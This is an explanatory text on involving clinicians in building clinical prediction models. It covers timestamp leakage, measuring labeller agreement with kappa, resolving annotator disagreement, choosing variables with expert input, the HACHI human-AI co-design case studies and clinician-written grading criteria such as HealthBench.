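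Timestamps don't always solve the problem, because the recorded time can be earlier than the time of entry. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who sees a patient at about 8:20 and types up the observation at 10:13 with the earlier time. Software may also fill in a default of 8:00 for an entry made at 11:31. A model that updates the patient's risk every hour would then train on information three and a half hours before anyone entered it. The delay is longer for blood cultures, because a positive result often arrives more than a day after the nurse takes the sample. The ward team should use the time of the result when a culture is an input, and the time of the sample when it helps to define the outcome, because that is when the patient had the infection.

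Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction first, then ask whether staff would know each variable by then. They suggest relying on the time the system stored each entry, checking doubtful cases with clinicians, and publishing a short statement of these assumptions. Sometimes the team has to remove whole events. In *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, the developers dropped outpatient visits in the 24 hours before an unplanned admission because such visits are probably already part of the admission.

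### Labels and how to measure agreement

The ward team can take its labels from the records, which show who went to intensive care. Other projects need people to read notes or images and label them, and clinicians have little time for this. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, five doctors read 300 notes and judged whether each note's writer thought the patient was getting better or worse. The researchers found it very hard to recruit even five. Albu and colleagues add that a hospital wanting to re-test its model a year after launch would need the same experts to label new cases in the same way, which is rarely feasible.

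If two clinicians label the same records, for example as "deteriorating" or "not deteriorating", the team can see how far they agree.

| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First clinician: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 records, but some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

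k = (po - pe) / (1 - pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected if each clinician assigned the same number of yeses at random. Each clinician says "yes" to 30% of the records, so by chance they would both say "yes" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both say "no" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes pe 0.58. With po at 0.80, kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, so the clinicians achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

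Rare conditions lower kappa sharply. If the two clinicians each say "yes" to six records but agree on only two of them, they still agree on 90 noes, so po is 0.92. But pe is now about 0.89, so kappa drops to 0.29. Reporting only "92% agreement" would hide that the clinicians mostly disagreed about who was ill. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* found a similar pattern. The readers' overall agreement score was 0.87, but it was 0.97 for the absence of a finding and only 0.25 for its presence, which is what a model has to learn.

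The words used to describe kappa values are not much help either, since 0.55 is "moderate" on one widely used scale and "weak" on another. A high kappa also does not mean that the labels are right, because two clinicians trained in the same department may make the same mistake.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines how disagreement between the clinicians who label data affects a model. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 records on a five-point scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six facts about each patient, such as heart rate, oxygen level and the dose of adrenaline. Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa measure for more than two people.

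The researchers trained a random forest on each of the eleven consultants' labels, then ran all the models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died there within the hour. The models' average pairwise kappa was 0.255, with a range of -0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave than for those about to die.

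One consultant gave an E to 10% of the Glasgow records and another to 1.7%. Models trained on their labels rated 11.2% and 1.5% of the Swiss records as E. A model could learn either consultant's labels fairly well, so both were probably consistent but drew the line in different places. A hospital that hired one of them to label its data would get a different tool from a hospital that hired the other.

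Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained a model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants, which scored 0.254, and another on the vote of only those consultants whose labels a model could learn well, which scored 0.438. They recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before taking a vote. The evidence for this is weak, because both models scored below 0.5. The score is in effect the share of patients classified correctly, and half of the test patients were discharged alive, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 0.5. The models did worse because they often gave a middle grade, which always counted as wrong. Choosing experts by learnability may also favour those who use simple criteria over those who are right.

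With only 60 training records, a few careless slips could make the models diverge. No consultant labelled the same record twice, so Sylolypavan and colleagues can't tell slips from real differences of opinion. They also conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose labels a team should prefer, but the consultants were anonymous and the researchers did not know who was senior.

A later study, *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), tested language models that advise specialists on cancer treatment, and had two oncologists check 50 of its labels. One agreed with all 50 and the other with 34, a kappa of 0.553. Twelve of the 16 disagreements fell into three patterns, the most common being missing clinical information (seven cases). The oncologist who agreed every time had applied the written definitions strictly, while the other may have judged some cases by how oncologists prefer to practise. If so, the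 perfect score came from following the instructions and does not show which oncologist has better judgement.

### Settling disagreements

The simplest method is a majority vote. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a colorectal surgeon, a surgical resident and a medical graduate student graded 1,018 photographs. All three agreed on 480, and a two-to-one vote decided 536. A vote is quick and gives each grader equal weight, so the student and the resident could outvote the surgeon.

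The number of clinicians who must agree also affects the labels. For *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, five clinicians watched videos for involuntary movements, and the researchers compared rules that required three, four or all five of them to see a symptom. A stricter rule makes the positive labels more certain but labels more doubtful cases as negative, so a clinician should say whether false positives or missed symptoms are worse. Statistical methods can also give some labellers' votes more weight. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several that estimate each labeller's reliability from the pattern of agreement. These methods don't need a senior doctor, but they assume that every image has one correct answer.

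Discussion takes longer but can improve the instructions as well as the labels. Two oncologists who talked through those seven cases would soon notice that they had different rules for missing information, and the team could write down one rule for everybody. However, a junior doctor may give way to a professor without being persuaded.

In senior adjudication, an experienced clinician decides the disputed cases. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements using the same records up to the same cut-off date. The haematologist also noted whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision. If the haematologist could not answer a question, the team left it out, which is honest but removes the hardest cases from the test.

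Most teams adjudicate once and treat the result as final. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in medical text, gave some passages to two adjudicators because medical experts can disagree at this stage too. Senior clinicians' time is also scarce. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), doctors reviewed 50 cases, chosen from those where an older label and a recomputed one differed most. This uses their time where it probably matters most, but they will not see cases where both labels are wrong in the same way.

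A language model might take over some of this work. *AcuityBench* (2026) includes 217 cases in which doctors disagreed about how urgently a patient needed care. When researchers showed the doctors' ratings to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model changed its answer in 70 cases. In 77 of the 165 cases with a clear most common rating, its final answer differed from that rating. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responded to the reasons for the disagreement and didn't just adopt the most common rating. That is possible, but these cases have no agreed answer, so nobody can tell whether the model's answers in those 77 cases were better.

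The remaining option is to keep the disagreement in the label. If three of five clinicians say "yes", the label is 0.6 instead of 1. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that forcing a definite label favours overconfident models. If one model gives this patient a 60% risk and another gives 95%, their squared errors against a label of 1 are 0.16 and 0.0025, so the overconfident model scores better. Against a label of 0.6, the errors are 0 and about 0.12, and the first model scores better. Keeping the disagreement suits cases that are truly uncertain, but not those where two of the five clinicians overlooked something, so the team still has to ask the clinicians why they disagreed.

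### When the labels are finished

In *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, Yu, Amini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of models that outline the heart's chambers and vessels on scans of people born with heart defects. They found that doctors and radiologists, the intended users, were often no longer involved once they had labelled the images. Only two of the studies asked clinicians to evaluate the model, and only those two built clinical knowledge into its design.

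One reason is that ten of the studies used only public datasets that were already labelled, so the modellers had nobody to ask about a strange outline. Five studies did not say who made the labels. In the others, the "experts" ranged from radiologists to trained students whose work a specialist checked. The field is small and specialised, and clinicians may have helped in ways that the papers don't mention.

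Two studies checked their labels carefully. In one, 17 resident physicians outlined the scans, three junior radiologists reviewed them, and a senior radiologist looked at anything doubtful. In the other, a cardiology fellow with eight years' experience drew the outlines and a paediatric cardiologist with 20 years' experience approved them. Neither study measured how much the labellers differed, which would have been useful to know for the small vessels, where the models did worst. For the veins that return blood from the lungs, one model's overlap with the human outline was only 0.631 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These vessels have thin walls and vary a lot between patients, so two cardiologists might not match each other much better. Yu and colleagues could not tell from the studies how much of the error came from the models and how much from the labels.

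## Building the model with clinicians

Once the ward team has its table and labels, it can fit its model. An algorithm calculates the numbers inside the model, but people decide which variables the algorithm may use and what counts as a good result. Clinicians can propose variables, say whether each one should raise or lower the risk, and judge how harmful each kind of error is. They can also name the patient groups the model must serve equally well and decide how simple the model has to be.

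### What the algorithm cannot decide

Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most common kinds of clinical prediction model. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 - p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

Here p is the risk of deteriorating, and p / (1 - p) is the odds. Each x is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for breathing fast and 0 for not, and the algorithm sets each coefficient b to fit the training data. If the coefficient for fast breathing is 1.1, breathing fast multiplies the odds by about three (e to the power 1.1) when the other facts are the same. A negative coefficient lowers the odds.

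A nurse doesn't need to know statistics to object when a risk model gives fast breathing a negative coefficient. The unexpected sign may come from an error in the data or from effective treatment. One well-known model, for example, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. The sign may also be harmless, because each coefficient describes the effect of one variable when the others stay the same, and two variables that measure almost the same thing can end up with opposite signs. An unexpected sign is therefore a reason to investigate before deleting anything.

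Clinicians also have to say how bad each kind of error is. Suppose they consider a missed deterioration nine times as harmful as an unnecessary bedside check. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm of not checking is 9p, and the expected harm of checking is 1 - p. Checking is better when 9p is greater than 1 - p, so when the risk is above 10%. In general, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. The 10% threshold works only if about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% do deteriorate.

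The team could instead make every deteriorating patient count nine times during training. The alerts would be much the same, but the risk estimates would be too high. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get a score of about 50%, so the scores could not be read as probabilities.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results in a small group. If 5% of ward patients have dementia, the model can be badly wrong about them with little effect on its overall accuracy. Data scientists can calculate accuracy for any group in the records, but a nurse is more likely to know that patients with dementia seldom report breathlessness, and so to see the need to check the model's accuracy for them.

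How simple the model must be depends on who will enter the data. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) presents a risk score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, that includes a short version for staff without time to enter many variables. The developers kept the 21 variables that passed three statistical selection methods, then cut these to 13 by manual inspection. A model that reads the patient's record automatically could use far more variables.

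Even a very informative variable is no use if staff can't get it. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* gives the example of a tool for finding women at risk of depression around childbirth. Answers to an anxiety questionnaire would predict depression well, but health staff don't routinely have them, so the guidance advises leaving them out.

### Variables chosen by clinicians or by algorithms

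Statisticians generally prefer experts to choose the variables before anyone looks at how they relate to the outcome, according to *Enhanced Risk Stratification for Children and Young Adults*, a study of childhood leukaemia. If a team tests 100 variables unrelated to the outcome, about five will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. When the team fits a model to the same data, those five look more important than they are, and a slightly different sample of patients would have produced a different five.

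Having experts choose the variables is also difficult, because they can think of a great many. For *Application of a practice-based approach in variable selection*, researchers preparing a model of delirium in hospital found 504 candidate variables in 34 earlier studies and asked nine experts which ones were associated with delirium. At least two experts endorsed each of 484 clinical concepts, but all nine agreed on only 40, so requiring two votes instead of nine made the list about twelve times as long.

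Few studies directly compare the accuracy of expert and automatic variable selection. *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models* did so for deaths among people with coronary artery disease. The experts' variables predicted death better than the variables with the least missing data, but slightly worse than variables chosen by testing each one against survival. A method that selected variables while fitting the model did best. In *Functional Outcome Prediction in Ischemic Stroke*, machine learning and ordinary regression performed about equally well with either expert or automatic selection. Hospital records contain many variables with overlapping information, which is probably why quite different lists can predict about equally well.

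Clinicians can also filter what an algorithm proposes. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths among intensive care patients with asthma. Their software looked for laboratory results that changed after a drug or procedure and ranked these patterns by how strongly they were linked to death. Three of the researchers then removed the patterns that made no clinical sense for asthma, including many of the top-ranked ones. Models that used only the remaining laboratory tests were about as accurate and simpler, which helps anyone who has to maintain or explain them.

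The recent study *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* reversed the usual order by putting clinical review after algorithmic variable selection. Four selection algorithms voted on the variables, and the researchers reviewed those with at least three votes. They considered whether each variable made clinical sense, was available at admission and meant the same thing at every hospital, and whether it might leak the outcome. Eight variables remained. A review at this stage can catch bad variables, but it is unlikely to bring back a good one that the algorithms rejected.

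Some researchers now use a language model in place of a clinical expert. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, compared five ways of choosing diagnosis codes to predict opioid use disorder. The language model's choices performed worse on their own than the data-driven ones but added clinically meaningful signals. No clinicians made a list for comparison, so it is unclear whether they would have added the same signals.

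### Twenty minutes of clinicians' time

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of clinicians' contribution because it compares the same model with and without their input. The study, from two children's intensive care units in California, aimed to predict when a child on a ventilator could have the breathing tube taken out.

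An algorithm produced 46 rules, each describing a subgroup of children by a few facts, such as a low ventilator pressure. In a survey that took about 20 minutes, the researchers asked 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists whether children in each subgroup had a higher or lower chance than the rest of coming off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' answers and once by the data, then removed the rules where the two rankings differed most. They gave more weight to a difference if the clinicians agreed among themselves.

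In the unit that had supplied the training data, the AUC was essentially the same without clinicians' input (0.817) as with it (0.814). In the second unit, their input raised it from 0.791 to 0.799. This pattern is plausible, because clinicians' input should help more in the second unit if it removes quirks of the first. But the gain amounts to only about seven or eight more pairs of children ranked correctly in every 1,000, and Digitale and colleagues think it is probably too small to matter clinically. They also tried seven versions and had no spare data for choosing among them, so the best version's result may slightly overstate its performance.

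The clinicians and the training data disagreed most about children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of these children came off it successfully 12 hours later, yet the clinicians rated them among the most likely to do so. In the other two datasets, 20% and 40% did, so the zero was partly a quirk of the training data. The clinicians may also have misread the question. Digitale and colleagues suspect that "12 hours" suggested a child who was already nearly ready, when it only marked the time of the prediction. If the clinicians all misread it in the same way, their ratings would agree, and that agreement could be mistaken for certainty.

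A Chinese team got a larger gain from a similar method. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an intensive care warning system from second-by-second heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen readings. They converted a random forest into 3,198 rules and pruned them statistically to 389. Clinicians then reviewed and scored the rules, and 180 remained after retraining.

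The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

It rose from 0.48 with all the rules to 0.52 after pruning and 0.56 after the clinicians' review. The last step also included retraining, so the final gain can't be attributed to the clinicians alone.

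On American patients, the final system caught 1,045 of 2,529 events (41%), with a median warning of 20 minutes, and more than 70% of its alerts were correct. The original random forest, with its threshold set to maximise F1, caught 1,109 events and gave 40 minutes' warning, but with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' rules were conservative. Their system produced little more than one alert per patient per day, which nurses would probably welcome, but it missed more than half of the events. Which system is better depends on the relative harm of missed events and false alarms, which the F1 score does not take into account.

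### HACHI's two loops

In these studies clinicians gave their views once. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) instead asked clinicians and data scientists to work over several rounds, reviewing a model and changing how it was built. Their system, HACHI, uses a language model to find variables in clinical notes. Notes contain too many possible variables for a team to try them all by hand. "Smoking", for instance, could mean smoking now, having smoked in the past or trying to quit.

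HACHI turns every variable into a yes/no question about the patient. Its inner loop runs without people:

1. The language model reads each patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient. A simple statistical model finds the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome.
2. The language model uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose questions, such as whether the note mentions a headache.
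3. It answers each question for each patient, which turns the notes into a table.
4. The software tries each new question in place of one in the current model, fits a logistic regression to the training data and keeps the best replacement if the AUC on the validation data improves. It then moves on to the next question in the model.

In the outer loop, clinicians and data scientists meet to discuss the results. A web page shows them the chosen questions, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients for whom the model was wrong, and the model's score on held-out data. The data scientists turn the conclusions into new instructions for the language model, or into changes to the data or code, and the inner loop starts again. Each round took the team one to two hours.

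### Four rounds on children's head injuries

The first project concerned children who come to an emergency department after a blow to the head. A CT scan shows whether the brain is injured, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only those who need it. Many use a rule called PECARN, which misses very few brain injuries but leads to scans for many children who don't have one.

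The team had one paediatric emergency clinician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They used the notes of 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without, from the Oakland and Mission Bay (San Francisco) campuses of a children's hospital. They limited the model to five questions because PECARN is also short. The specificities in the table are at a sensitivity of about 90%.

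| Round | AUC | Specificity | What the team noticed | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 48% | "Brain bleed" is known only after a scan, and another question was about how staff write notes | Removed children who already had scan results; required questions to be about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | 62% | A normal score on a test of consciousness raised the estimated risk | Required each coefficient to have the expected sign |
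| 3 | 0.90 | 75% | The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave both campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | 81% | The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | Stopped |

Before the first round, the team had tried to prevent data leakage by using only notes written before the scan. But some children had been transferred from another hospital with a diagnosis, which staff wrote in those notes. "Brain bleed" is an excellent predictor, but an emergency doctor knows that a bleed can only be seen on a scan, so a tool for deciding whom to scan cannot use it. Removing children who already had scan results left 304 of the 400 cases. The other faulty question asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard test of consciousness. Staff probably record the score more carefully when they are worried, so the model was learning from their record-keeping habits.

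In the second round, a *normal* score in a child aged two or over raised the estimated risk. For the next round, the data scientists proposed that the software accept a new question only if its coefficient had the sign the language model predicted, so that a symptom raised the risk and a reassuring finding lowered it. This produced a list that doctors could accept, with no loss of AUC. But a rule like this hides a strange result and leaves its cause unknown. It would also reject a variable whose surprising sign was correct.

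After the third round, the team calculated the AUC for each campus. Oakland had supplied three times as many patients as Mission Bay, and the model relied heavily on loss of consciousness, which separated injured from uninjured children well in Oakland but poorly at Mission Bay. The team found this clinically plausible because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, while Mission Bay sees a broader mix. They then gave the two campuses equal weight in training, so each Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an Oakland child. This narrowed the AUC gap between the campuses from 0.22 to 0.13 without lowering Oakland's AUC.

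The final model asks whether the child:

- lost consciousness (which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by 4.9)
- has an altered mental state (2.1)
- has a headache (1.3)
- had a head trauma (1.1)
- walks normally (0.8)

A child who lost consciousness and has an altered mental state has about ten times the odds of a child with neither. Asking about head trauma seems pointless for children with head injuries, and the answer was "yes" for 95% of them. Most of the others had a suspected injury that no one had seen. The answer changes the odds by less than a tenth, so a clinician might reasonably want to replace the question.

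Feng and colleagues compared the model with PECARN, which had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes, and with a list of risk factors drawn up once and never revised, which reached 0.88. PECARN's developers aimed for very high sensitivity, so its AUC understates its usefulness. It had a specificity of 56% at a sensitivity of 94%, while the final HACHI model had a specificity of 81% at a sensitivity of 91%. These figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval for HACHI's specificity is 55% to 88%. Emergency doctors may also reject a tool that misses nine of every 100 injured children, even if it avoids many scans.

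### The kidney model

The second project predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the week after general surgery. An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists used anaesthetists' preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't. The model had ten questions.

The first version reached an AUC of only 0.60. The team noticed that all the questions were about the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. They changed the instructions, and the anaesthetist suggested examples such as the length of the operation and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The AUC rose to 0.70.

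For the third round, the team asked for precise definitions, so that two clinicians would answer a question the same way. "High-risk surgery" became "major surgery", with examples such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 ml. The anaesthetist also thought that patients' regular medicines might matter, but the final list had no question specifically about them. The AUC rose again, to 0.73.

This project had a better test than the head-injury one because the team collected data on a second set of patients from a later period. The three versions scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76 on these patients. Adding surgical questions still gave a large improvement, but the small gain from more precise wording disappeared, although precise questions should still be easier to use. An established kidney risk score and a one-time list of 30 factors both scored 0.67 on the same patients.

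### Did the clinicians make the difference?

Feng and colleagues did not run HACHI for the same number of rounds with data scientists alone, which would be the obvious way to test what the clinicians contributed. No clinician wrote the one-time list for the study, so it does not represent consulting a clinician only once. For head injuries, the list combined variables that PECARN's developers had once considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. For kidney injury, it came from OpenEvidence alone.

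Comparing the first round with the last does not isolate the clinicians' contribution either. In the head-injury project, the team removed patients after the first round and reweighted the rest after the third, so the scores do not describe the same task. The team also looked at results on held-out data in every round before deciding what to change, which makes later scores on those data less trustworthy. In the kidney project, the first result was poor partly because the team's starting instructions asked only about patient characteristics. Better instructions might have produced much of the gain immediately. Running the software's inner search loop for longer probably would not have helped, because Feng and colleagues tried it and saw no significant improvement.

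It is also hard to say who noticed what, because the paper credits most discoveries to the "clinical AI team". Doctors were best placed to spot the brain bleed, but any careful data scientist could have compared the two campuses. The data scientists suggested the sign rule, and the expected signs came from the language model. The clearest individual contributions by a clinician are the anaesthetist's suggestions about surgery and medicines.

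People without clinical training can contribute a lot. In *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction*, Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues (2026) guided AI agents through three hospital prediction tasks. They worked in a department of biomedical engineering and informatics, and they describe the people guiding the agents as analysts. For predicting readmission within 30 days, the F1 score rose from 0.846 to 0.896 after analysts told the agent to use patients' demographics and past emergency costs, and to look for phrases such as "wound care instructions" instead of single words. For predicting who would be ready to go home, the agent first used only the type of ward and the reason for admission. Adding vital signs, which most people could suggest without clinical training, raised the score from 0.49 to 0.67.

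The faults that HACHI's users found are better evidence for the value of clinical review than the scores are. A model that relied on "brain bleed" would have been useless for deciding whom to scan, yet it had the highest AUC of the four.

### Building without a data scientist

In HACHI, clinicians depend on data scientists to turn their comments into instructions and code. The coding-agent system by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, removes that step. In April 2026, before the experiments on 12 tasks, they tested it on five tasks: two on photographs of skin lesions, two on wrist fractures and one on collapsed lungs. Each task needed at most about 20 hours of computing.

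One request asked for help telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, and ended, "Please try your best to not miss a single case." With specificity fixed at 80%, the agent's first model caught 60% of melanomas and its final model caught 91%, still missing about one in eleven. Missing none is an impossible target, and a data scientist would have asked how many false alarms the clinic could accept in return for fewer misses.

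The agent also used techniques that few clinicians would know. In one wrist task, only 425 of about 8,000 training images had boxes marking the fracture, and nobody told the agent this. It trained a model on those 425, used that model to draw boxes on thousands more, and then trained again on both sets. The share of fractures found rose from 51% to 72%, with only slightly more false alarms.

The collapsed-lung task included a warning about chest drains. In the training images, 60% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 10% of the others. The agent balanced the training images so that drains were no longer a useful clue, and penalised the model for features that revealed a drain. Patients with a drain made up 60% of false positives in the model built without these measures and 31% in the model built with them, which is still about three times the share expected by chance.

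These results depend on who wrote the requests. Zhao and colleagues call them "clinician-like" but do not identify a practising clinician as the author of any of them. They work in a hospital radiology department and already knew about the drains, which are a well-documented pitfall. Because the original images had no drain labels, they also had to supply a second model that recognises drains, trained on another set of X-rays. The experiment shows that the agent can act on a good warning, but not that a busy radiologist would think to give one or would have the labels to support it.

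Building a model with an agent is faster, but the model gets less scrutiny. The agent keeps a change when the score on the validation data rises, and a leaked variable raises that score because the validation data contain the same leak. An agent using this rule on the head-injury notes would probably have kept "brain bleed". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot reliably find a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, Zhang and Coston found that even newer language models rarely allowed for the effects of past care unless the request described them. A clinician working alone with an agent should at least ask for the most influential variables, or the image regions the model uses, and for separate results by hospital and patient group, which a data scientist would usually check without being asked.

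### When the model comes from elsewhere

Many newer health tools are built on a general language model that a technology company has already trained. A hospital that uses such a model to draft discharge letters can't choose its variables or check the signs of its coefficients, but its clinicians can write instructions, such as "list every medicine that was stopped and why". They can also write reference answers, which are examples of good letters to compare with the model's, and grading criteria, which are useful because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

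The best-known example of clinician-written criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician, and 48,562 different criteria for judging the model's replies, or roughly ten per conversation.

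Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative. Suppose someone writes about chest pain at night, and the doctors' criteria are "urges emergency care" (10 points), "asks when the pain began" (5 points) and "suggests waiting until morning" (minus 10 points). A reply that urges emergency care but asks nothing gets 10 of 15 possible points, or 67%. A reply that asks when the pain began but suggests waiting gets minus 5 points. Like the harms in the ward team's threshold, the points determine how much a dangerous error counts compared with a minor omission. If the doctors had given "suggests waiting until morning" only minus 2 points, the second reply would have scored 20%.

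Doctors could not grade every reply from every new model, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades them. The Decoder reports that its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other. This is a reasonable standard, but it means the grader is no more reliable than one extra doctor on questions where doctors disagree. OpenAI also chose the doctors, built the test, supplied the grader and used it to rate its own models.

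Doctors who wrote their own replies without AI scored lowest, below OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 models. Doctors had been able to improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them. Part of the difference in scores may come from the test awarding points for completeness, which favours long replies, while doctors tend to write short ones.

A model with a good average score can still give dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Clinicians who write criteria for a hospital's own tool should therefore ask to see the worst of several replies to the same question, because a patient gets only one reply and it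 could be the worst.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which includes tasks such as documentation and medical research. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than doctors on the test, with the largest gains on those two kinds of task.

The doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria had a different kind of influence from the anaesthetist in the kidney project. They set the standard for replies, but OpenAI decided what to do when a model fell short of it. A hospital's own clinicians have even less control over the model, and the company may replace it at any time. But the clinicians can keep their criteria and rerun the same cases on the new version before anyone relies on it.

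## Giving and testing clinical reasons for technical choices

The ward team makes dozens of technical choices while building its model. Many rest on something a clinician said in a meeting, which nobody may remember a year later. A clinical justification is a stated, checkable medical or care-process reason for a technical choice. It records the choice, the alternatives, the reason, who gave it, and what would show it to be wrong. The table gives these details for four choices in the fictional ward model.

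| Choice | Alternatives | Reason | Who gave it | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split age at 75 | Use age in years, as a curve | Patients over 75 get worse faster | Ward doctor | Risk estimates are too low for patients just under 75 |
| Enter missing lactate as "not taken" | Fill in the average; assume a normal result | Doctors skip the test when a patient looks well | Ward doctor | Untested patients deteriorate as often as tested ones |
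| Drop oxygen flow rate | Keep it | Nurses often chart it hours late | Night nurse | System logs show that most entries arrive within the hour |
| Alert at 10% risk | Alert at 5% or 20% | A missed case is nine times as bad as a needless check | Doctor and nurses together | Other staff give a very different ratio |

The last column matters most because a reason like "older patients are frailer" would support almost any way of handling age, and no result could count against it. The fourth column matters because a night nurse knows when colleagues chart the oxygen flow, which a professor of intensive care may not know.

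Subedar and colleagues argue that researchers who publish their code or a list of cut-offs also need to explain why each cut-off suits the clinical problem. For example, they set their own upper limit on heart rate at 600 beats per minute because an adult's heart rate can reach 500 in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm. A lower limit could delete readings from patients in the greatest danger.

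### Refitting the model with the alternative

The most direct test of a reason is to refit the model with the alternative and compare the two versions on the validation data for accuracy, calibration and results for different patient groups. Calibration means that predicted risks match observed rates, as the 10% alert threshold requires.

Suppose the ward model has an AUC of 0.85 with age split at 75 and 0.86 with age modelled as a curve. Despite the similar AUCs, the split version predicts 16 deteriorations among 400 patients aged 65 to 74, but 28 occur. Its average predicted risk across all patients could still be right, because it overestimates the risk of people in their thirties. Only comparing predictions with outcomes by age group shows that the doctor's cut-off is in the wrong place.

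*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of using age and other measurements to predict death from pneumonia. Medical experts on an earlier project had divided the measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age, such as 69 to 72. Using these ranges lowered the AUC by about 0.01 compared with fitting curves to the data. A team might accept that loss if staff have to add up the score by hand, but has little reason to if a computer does it.

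Choices about missing data need another check, because two versions of a model can be equally accurate while relying on different variables. Andrys-Olek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, used data on 568 patients examined for bladder cancer. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and identified the ten most important variables each time. With 30% deleted, their own method kept nine of its original ten, while a widely used tree-based method kept six. Among women alone, the two methods kept seven and six. A clinician who had approved the original list would therefore have approved a list that depended partly on how complete the records were. The ward team would need a harder test than random deletion, because lactate results are not missing at random.

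The team can't settle every choice by refitting the model. It has to ask people how much worse a missed deterioration is than a needless check, because it can't learn that from data, however much it has.

### Asking other clinicians

A second clinician should answer before seeing the first one's answer. Someone who hears "Dr Shah says untested patients are usually well, do you agree?" will probably say yes. A better question is "What does it usually mean when a patient on your ward has no lactate result?" The team can ask several people about several choices and use kappa to measure their agreement. Agreement is weaker evidence than a successful refit, because colleagues can make the same mistake.

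When experts differ, the team can use a Delphi panel, which *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences* (Oneto and Chicco, 2025) lists among the ways to bring different views together. Panel members answer a question separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and they answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until agreement reaches a level set in advance. Anonymity makes it easier for a nurse to disagree with a consultant than it would be in a face-to-face meeting.

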